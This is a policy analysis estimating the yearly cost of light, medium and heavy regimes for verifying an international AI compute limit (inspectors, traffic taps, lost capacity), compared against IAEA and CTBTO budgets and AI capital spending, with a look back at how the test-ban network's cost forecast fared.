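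Carnegie's estimate applies when a finished building has to wait for inspectors or monitoring equipment before its chips arrive. A three-month delay at a single 100-megawatt site costs $178 million, almost as much as the $192 million for a year of quarterly inspections at all 200 sites in the reference case. If an agency hired too few inspectors to save money, the delays could easily cost operators more than the agency saved. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting data centers during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Inspectors already on site could install and test their equipment before the chips arrived.

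## The total bill, its share of AI spending and the assumptions that drive it

The separate estimates add up to three possible bills for the reference case, one for each verification regime. In a light regime, four inspectors visit each of the 200 sites every quarter, and taps record traffic leaving the buildings. A medium regime adds taps that sample traffic between chips, and operators lose 1 percent of their computing capacity to checks and restrictions. A heavy regime, for parties that don't trust taps inside the data centers, keeps inspectors on duty at every site around the clock. Operators lose 10 percent of capacity, mostly because chips that nobody can verify have to stay off.

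The table spreads the price of the taps over five years.

| Cost per year | Light | Medium | Heavy | Published inputs | Assumed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and support staff | $192 million | $192 million | $2.4 billion | Staff per inspector at the IAEA | Visits or shifts, team size, field days, $400,000 per employee |
| Taps on outside traffic | $33 million | $33 million | $33 million | Upper limit of 0.01% of data center cost; price of a campus | 200 sites, five-year life |
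| Taps among chips | none | $0.7–4.9 billion | none | 0.2–1.5% of data center cost; price of a campus | 200 sites, five-year life |
| Lost capacity | none | $2.5 billion | $24.6 billion | Price of a campus | Share lost; life of chips and buildings |
| **Total** | **$0.2 billion** | **$3.3–7.6 billion** | **$27 billion** | | |

The largest cost in the heavy regime depends on the least supported assumption, the share of computing capacity that a verified limit would take out of use. Nobody has published an estimate of that share, so the 1 percent and 10 percent used here are round numbers. One percent would cover regular re-computation and memory checks, but it would be too low if the agreement required confidential computing everywhere, which alone could take up 7 percent of capacity.

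The totals also leave out the chip registry, the search for undeclared sites and audits of compute records. Together these cost about $230 million a year. Including them would double the cost of the light regime to $455 million and hardly change the cost of the heavy one.

Spreading the equipment cost over five years hides the higher spending at the start. *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass, 1996) found that governments spend most of the money for a typical treaty between its signature and the first few years after it enters into force. If operators bought all the taps at once, the first year of the medium regime would cost $6.1 billion to $27.4 billion. The top of that range is as much as a year of the heavy regime would cost. A shortage of optical switches would probably slow installation anyway.

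### Comparisons with agency budgets and capital spending

The IAEA figure below is the €223.7 million the agency planned for nuclear verification in 2026, including donations it still hoped to receive. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about $257 million. The CTBTO's 2026 budget, part of which is in euros, comes to $148 million at the same rate. The capital spending figure is $800 billion, Van Nieuwerburgh's minimum for five American companies in 2026.

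| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the IAEA's verification budget | 0.9 | 13–30 | 105 |
| Multiple of the CTBTO's budget | 1.5 | 23–51 | 183 |
| Share of the five companies' capital spending | 0.03% | 0.42–0.95% | 3.4% |
| Share of the yearly cost of the data centers | 0.09% | 1.4–3.1% | 11% |

The multiples in the first two rows exaggerate the difference between the agencies. Lost capacity makes up 91 percent of the heavy regime's cost, and operators would bear it, whereas the IAEA's budget leaves out what its inspections cost the owners of nuclear plants. The light regime's inspectors and support staff would cost 25 percent less than the IAEA's verification work, and the heavy regime's would cost about nine times as much as that work.

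The denominator in the third row has little to do with the reference case, because it covers only one year's purchases and the verifier also has to watch everything bought in earlier years. The most expensive taps among chips, for example, have an upfront price of $24.6 billion. That is 1.5 percent of the $1.64 trillion of assets and 3.1 percent of a year's capital spending, or 0.6 percent of a year's capital spending if the price is spread over five years. All three percentages are correct, so a quoted percentage is ambiguous unless it comes with its denominator and the period over which the price is spread.

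The last row avoids this problem by comparing the yearly cost of verification with the yearly cost of the data centers in the reference case, which is $246 billion when spread over their working lives. By this measure the heavy regime costs 11 percent of that amount, which sounds much less affordable than 3.4 percent.

Some of the $800 billion isn't spent on AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. If a quarter of it went to other things, the heavy regime's cost as a share of AI spending would rise from 3.4 to 4.5 percent. But the $800 billion also leaves out a lot of AI investment. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how these companies increasingly lease data centers from developers, infrastructure funds and private equity firms. He expects the American buildout to cost about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or almost $1.3 trillion a year, whoever owns the assets. The heavy regime would cost 2.1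 percent of that yearly amount.

These percentages are not evidence of whether governments would pay. Companies spend $800 billion because they expect to earn it back, while an inspectorate would need tax money that could otherwise go to schools or armies. Krass noted in 1996 that funding for IAEA safeguards had been essentially level since 1984, although the number of facilities kept rising, and the current budget is also flat. If the United States and China split the inspectors' cost equally, each would pay $96 million a year under the light regime and $1.2 billion under the heavy one. The larger sum is more than two and a half times what the Trump administration requested for all US export controls in 2027.

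A levy on operators would avoid this problem. A levy of one percent of the five companies' capital spending would raise $8 billion a year, enough to pay for every inspector and tap in the medium regime. But the inspectorate would then depend on the industry it inspects for funding, and its income would fall whenever the industry cut capital spending.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the cheapest version of the medium regime, at $3.3 billion a year, and changes one assumption at a time.

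| Change | Added cost per year |
|---|---|
| Capacity lost rises from 1% to 10% | $22.1 billion |
| Taps among chips cost 1.5% of the data center, not 0.2% | $4.3 billion |
| Resident inspectors replace quarterly visits | $2.2 billion |
| The agreement covers 28 million chips, not 20 million | $1.3 billion |
| The same chips are spread over 1,325 sites, not 200 | $1.1 billion |
| Chips and taps last four years, not five | $0.7 billion |
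| Inspectors must notice 0.1% of chips missing, not 1% | $0.5 billion |
| Cost per employee doubles to $800,000 | $0.2 billion |
| Chance of noticing missing chips rises from 95% to 99% | $0.03 billion |

Lost capacity has by far the largest effect on the total cost, and even small amounts of it are expensive. The whole light regime costs about as much as switching off every data center in the reference case for eight hours a year. If a verifier saved money on staff but caused one extra day of downtime at every site, the downtime would cost operators about three times as much as the whole light regime.

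How the smaller items rank depends on the inspection regime. Doubling the cost per employee adds only $192 million a year when inspectors visit quarterly, but $2.4 billion when they live on site. Resident inspectors at 1,325 sites would cost $15.9 billion, far more than you would expect from the two separate changes in the table.

The number of chips will probably not stay at 20 million either. About 28 million AI chips may already exist, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that data centers with 183 gigawatts of capacity will be finished in the United States alone by 2032, more than four times the capacity in the reference case. If prices per gigawatt stayed the same, losing 1 percent of those 183 gigawatts would cost $11 billion a year.

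If the verifier is only counting chips, greater confidence adds little to the cost. Checking about 460 chips per site instead of 300 raises the chance of noticing a 1 percent shortfall from 95 to 99 percent.

Confidence about what the chips are doing can cost far more. If one side insists on near certainty and the instruments can't provide it, the chips have to stay off, and the extra cost is the lost capacity. The degree of certainty the parties require may affect the cost more than any other choice they make, although it looks like the least important one in the last row of the table.

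### Lower thresholds and more sites

With a lower compute threshold, the verifier has to watch smaller clusters. The limits in the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared range from 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10^27 FLOP in two of the others. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-hours, or 33 H100s running for a year. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year would take about 33,000 H100s.

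| Limit | H100s that could reach it in a year | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 33,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,300 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 330 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 33 | 0.04 megawatts |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, with 70 percent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The highest limit would therefore apply to at most a few hundred to about a thousand data centers, and the lowest to tens of thousands. Many of these buildings contain no AI chips, which makes the counts too high. But the estimate also probably missed many Chinese data centers and those that companies run for themselves, and it predates most of the AI buildout, which makes the counts too low.

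Quarterly visits cost $960,000 per large site and about $96,000 per small site, where two inspectors would stay one day. Visiting every data center above 10 megawatts would cost $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion a year. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 megawatts would raise that to $1 billion to $2.9 billion and require up to 7,200 employees. Governments could afford this, because even the highest figure is close to the cost of losing 1 percent of capacity in the reference case.

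Finding the small sites is a bigger problem than paying to visit them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centers, and it found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers, which are unusual on a small building, while a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter shipping container.

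As algorithms improve, a regime has to monitor smaller sites, even if it starts with a high limit. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 in a little over six years to keep covering the same capability. The first-year budget could therefore be a poor estimate of what verification would cost by the seventh year.

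### If AI investment falls

In November 2026, share prices fell, wiping out about $3 trillion. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) blame the fall mainly on doubts that AI revenue will justify the investment. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. They also expect local opposition to slow construction and developers to shift computing from training to serving customers.

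If the five companies cut their capital spending to $400 billion, about what they spent in 2025, every share in the comparison would double, because the existing chips would still need monitoring. The light regime would cost 0.06 percent of that spending, the medium one 0.8 to 1.9 percent and the heavy one 6.8 percent.

But doubling overstates the effect on the more expensive regimes, because computing capacity would also be worth less in a slump. If the value of that capacity fell by half, the heavy regime would cost $14.7 billion, or 3.7 percent of the lower capital spending, little more than before. The medium regime would cost 0.5 to 1.6 percent. Inspectors' salaries and the price of taps would not fall in the same way, so cost as a share of capital spending would rise most where verification relies on staff and equipment.

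The treaty itself could cause such a slump. Companies buy many of their chips to train larger models, and a low compute threshold would remove that reason to buy them. Comparing the cost of verifying a strict treaty with the investment planned without one therefore understates verification's share of AI spending. The comparison is fairer for a loose limit, which few companies would reach soon.

### Whether verification is cheap

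The argument that verification is cheap is strongest for the light regime. Its taps use proven technology, and Cankaya expects them to give more security per dollar than taps anywhere else in the network. Krass also compared costs after the Cold War, when Congress wanted arms control to prove its value for money. He pointed out that spending on arms control was tiny compared with spending on weapons, and argued that Congress should hold military spending to the same standard.

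Early estimates can also look low because each covers one device and leaves out the system around it. Cankaya's percentages cover only parts, while the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also needs physical monitoring and secured clusters. The next table uses the earlier estimates to list the costs that the medium total leaves out. It excludes the capacity used by checks because the 1 percent loss already includes it.

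| Item left out of the medium regime | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Registry, location checks and witnessed scrapping | $76 million |
| Search for undeclared sites | $54 million |
| Audits of compute records | $100 million |
| Secured clusters for re-computation | $360 million |
| Labor to install splitters | $200 million |
| Upkeep of taps, at 10% of their price | $0.3–2.5 billion |
| Storage of outside traffic | $0.01–1 billion |
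| Cameras and power meters | $68 million |
| Development of verification hardware | $20 million |
| **Total** | **$1.2–4.4 billion** |

These items raise the cost of the medium regime to between $4.6 billion and $12 billion a year, which would still be a modest 0.6 to 1.5 percent of the five companies' capital spending. The critics are right that the early estimates leave out a lot, in this case roughly 27 to 37 percent of the full cost.

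Integration could add more if the equipment interrupts the work it monitors. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips serving customers could earn $100,000 a day, so a $25,000 tap costs as much as six hours of lost sales. If faulty taps stopped each of the 78,000 units in the reference case for one day a year, operators would lose $7.8 billion in sales. Measured by the cost of the data centers instead of sales, the loss would be $674 million. Cankaya expects that taps with built-in spare parts can be as reliable as the network around them, but nobody has shown this at a working AI data center.

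Disputes would be expensive for a similar reason. One site in the reference case costs about $3.4 million a day, so shutting it for a month while governments argue over a suspicious reading would cost about $100 million. Ten such disputes a year would cost $1 billion, five times as much as the quarterly inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal and commercial obstacles may stop a regime before technical ones do, but they don't try to estimate them.

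The cost of lost secrets could exceed all the other costs combined or be close to zero. If each of 20 operators had a 1 percent chance per year of a leak that cost it $10 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year, but both the probability and the loss per leak are guesses. The US government does not seem to have worked out this cost for ordinary arms control. Krass reports that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found it hard to obtain any comparison of the secrets gained and lost through on-site inspections, and he doubted that one existed. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic facts such as a data center's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

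Both sides can be right, because they are counting different costs. Equipment and staff cost little compared with AI spending, even after adding what the early estimates omit. The heavy regime is expensive because monitoring fails and chips have to be switched off. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether the monitoring will work.

Experts disagree widely on that question, at least for features built into chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years, including production at scale, to "total impossibility". Suppose monitoring has an 80 percent chance of working, in which case the medium regime costs $3.3 billion, and a 20 percent chance of failing, in which case the parties fall back on the heavy one. The expected cost is $8.1 billion a year, and two-thirds of it comes from the less likely outcome, which the price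 of a working system leaves out.

### How a forecast for the test-ban network turned out

The test-ban monitoring network is a useful check on early estimates because its planners published a forecast before building most of it. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) put the remaining investment at $130 million to $140 million. Once operating, the system would cost $50 million a year to run, plus another $30 million to $40 million for verification staff. The working group called these figures a first preliminary outline.

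Building the stations cost much more than forecast. The commission's 1999 budget alone included $35.5 million (CTBTO 1998) to establish or upgrade them, about a quarter of the entire forecast. By mid-2025, the commission had devoted $557.6 million to installing and upgrading stations (CTBTO 2025). That is about four times the forecast, or $1.7 million for each of the 337 planned facilities.

Inflation explains part of the difference. If the average dollar was spent around 2008, when American prices were about a third higher than in 1997, the $557.6 million was worth roughly $415 million in 1997 dollars, still three times the forecast. The two figures also differ slightly in scope, since the forecast included investment in data processing, communications and on-site inspections, while the later figure covers only stations. But the later figure includes almost three decades of upgrades, and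 the planners may have counted only the original construction.

The work also took longer than planned. Ola Dahlman, who had chaired the working group in 1997, wrote in IAEA's *CTBT* (2006) that the system had proved harder, slower and more costly to establish than expected. He mentioned the difficulty of working with 92 host countries that had different laws and technical infrastructure, which a list of equipment would not have revealed. Two-thirds of the stations were complete by 2006, and the commission hoped to finish all but a few by the end of 2007. It had certified 83 percent of the facilities by 2015, according to CTBTO (2015), and 91 percent by the end of 2025.

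Running costs appear to be lower than forecast. The commission has spent about 80 percent of its money on verification over its lifetime. If that share still applies, verification takes about $118 million of the 2026 budget. Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so this is worth about $59 million in 1997 dollars, well below the forecast of $80 million to $90 million.

The commission's running costs are low partly because it does not yet carry out real inspections and has put off replacing equipment. CTBTO (2025) acknowledged at its science conference that many stations are nearing the end of their working lives after 25 years and need new investment. The EU shares the concern that the flat budget for 2026 and 2027 will harm the stations' upkeep.

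Cost estimates have a better record for inspections by people. Krass compared earlier estimates with what several arms-control treaties actually cost the United States and concluded that on-site inspection had consistently been cheaper than predicted. This makes the three regimes' cost estimates for inspectors more believable than those for taps. The record is less reassuring for resident inspectors, since Krass also noted that continuous monitoring at factory gates had fallen out of favor because it cost a lot for what it achieved.

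If taps overran by a factor of three, as the test-ban stations did, the medium regime would cost between $4.7 billion and $17.5 billion a year, not counting the omitted items. One case isn't enough to judge how likely that is. Data centers are easier to reach than monitoring stations in the Arctic or on remote islands, which should make installation cheaper. But taps, unlike seismic stations, could record the host's trade secrets, so data center operators would have much stronger reasons to dispute the details of installation.

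An overrun could also recur more often for an AI verifier than for the test-ban commission, which could use many of its stations for 25 years before replacing them. An AI verifier would have to buy new taps every four or five years, with each generation of chips. If the taps kept costing three times the estimate, the verifier would pay the overrun each time, but it would also have more chances to bring the price down.
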